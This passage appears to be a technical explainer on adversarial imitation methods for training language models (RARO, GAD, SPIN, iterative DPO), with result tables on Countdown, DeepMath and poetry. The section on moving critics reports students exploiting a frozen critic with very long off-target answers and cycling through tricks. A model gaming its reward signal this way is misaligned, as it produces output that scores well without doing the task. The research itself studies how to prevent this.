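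The critic maximizes its expected reward by declaring a tie whenever its chance of guessing correctly is below 55%. The two rewards add up to 1.15 for a tie and 1 otherwise, so the game is no longer zero-sum. This gives both players an incentive to settle on ties once the answers are hard to tell apart, but it also rewards a critic that stops learning to distinguish them. In one training run on mathematics, the critic's tie rate settled at about 70%.

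Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24; on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems; and on writing poems. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks. The poetry column shows how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to a published one.

| Method | Countdown | DeepMath | Poetry |
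|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Reward from the model's own probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The fine-tuned model learned to answer without reasoning first, so part of RARO's lead over it may come from reasoning alone. DeepMath is also a favourable test because the expert's answer is always correct. The two answers the critic compares therefore always include the correct one, although it is not labelled. Poetry has no correct answer, so it is closer to the tasks the method is meant for. On poetry, the rewards oscillated during training despite all the safeguards, although performance improved overall.

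### Doing without a separate critic

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models (2024)* introduces SPIN, which builds the policy into the critic as ASAF does. In each round, the current model π_old writes an answer y′ to a prompt whose expert answer is y. Training then fits a new model by minimising

−log σ(λ[log(π_new(y)/π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′)/π_old(y′))])

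The new model becomes π_old for the next round. The training loss has the same form as GAD's critic loss, with λ log(π_new/π_old) as the score, so the result of Ma and colleagues gives its solution. If λ = 1 and the data are unlimited, the new model equals the expert after one round.

With a smaller λ, the model overshoots the expert. In the one-decision task, suppose the old model takes each action half the time and the expert takes the first action 80% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the fully trained model would prefer the first action by 4^10 to one, or about a million to one. Stopping training early prevents this in practice, but λ and the amount of training then act as a step size that someone has to choose.

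Limited data also cause problems in methods without a separate critic. If each prompt has only one expert answer, the loss keeps falling as the model makes that answer more likely relative to its own, just as a discriminator's loss keeps falling when it can separate its samples perfectly. The loss depends only on this relative likelihood, so the expert's answer can become less likely during training if the model's own answers become less likely faster.

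Cai and colleagues tested iterative direct preference optimisation (DPO), a close relative of SPIN, as a baseline. Like SPIN, it trains the model over several rounds to prefer the expert's answer to its own. They started from the fine-tuned model and set the equivalent of λ to 0.1.

| Iterative DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, 1.5B | 40.4% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
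| DeepMath accuracy, 7B | 36.9% | 36.5% | 32.8% |
| Poetry score out of 100, 1.5B | 48.6 | 10.3 | 29.3 |
| Poetry score out of 100, 3B | 58.7 | 57.1 | 69.8 |

Extra rounds usually made the model worse, though the 3B model's poems improved in the third round. This is consistent with overshooting, but the experiment did not vary λ, and the researchers had less reason to tune the baseline than their own method, RARO.

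*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data (2024)* keeps a separate reward and learns it from the same demonstrations as supervised fine-tuning. It applies the two-level approach of ML-IRL to language models, with a penalty on the policy for departing from a reference model. For a whole answer y to a prompt q, the best policy has the closed form

π_r(y|q) ∝ π_ref(y|q) exp(r(q,y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. As with ML-IRL on robots, any advantage over fine-tuning has to come from limits on the reward or from the way training generalises from limited data.

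### Is a moving critic harder to exploit?

A policy can exploit errors in a fixed reward throughout training, whereas a critic that keeps training may correct them.

Chi and colleagues tested this directly. They fine-tuned a student, froze it, and trained a critic on its answers for two passes through the data. They then froze the critic and trained the student against it. After about 300 steps, the student began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked nothing like the teacher's. GAD, whose critic kept training, did not collapse this way over thousands of steps. The frozen critic had been trained on answers from only one version of the student, so it probably had not learned to give very long answers a low score. This is good evidence that continuing to train the critic can prevent at least one kind of exploitation, although it is a single comparison by GAD's own developers.

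A critic that keeps training can still fail if it trains only on recent answers. RARO draws half of the critic's comparisons from a replay buffer of all past answers. When Cai and colleagues removed the buffer, the policy cycled through tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had stopped training on them. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and the critic eventually labeled every comparison a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath with the 1.5B model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as supervised fine-tuning. This was the largest drop from removing any single component.

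Ma and colleagues made a similar change to GAD, replacing half of each critic batch with recent comparisons from earlier in training. The student still learned only from its new answers, and the critic needed no extra computation. This raised average results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over GAD across two students, three judges and four sets of prompts. The critic's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times under GAD.

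Old answers bias the reward, as they do in DAC's buffer. Ma and colleagues prove that mixing them with new answers makes the reward more accurate only if it reduces the variance by more than the squared bias it adds. In their example with two answers, A and B, the teacher gives A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20%. The best critic then scores A higher than B by 2.77. If half of the student answers used to train the critic come from earlier students that gave A half the time, the difference falls to 2.01. They describe this as a less excessive reaction to the latest student.

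But this change would not affect the student's update in their example, because GAD's version of GRPO divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a student gives A in two of eight answers, each A gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each B about −0.58, whether the scores differ by 2.77, 2.01 or 0.01. Old answers matter only when there are at least three different scores and their order or relative spacing changes. The division also magnifies small, possibly random differences when the student is already close to the teacher. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation (2026)* identifies converting critic scores into advantages as the key challenge for GAD. RARO leaves out the division, so a smaller difference in reward produces a smaller update.
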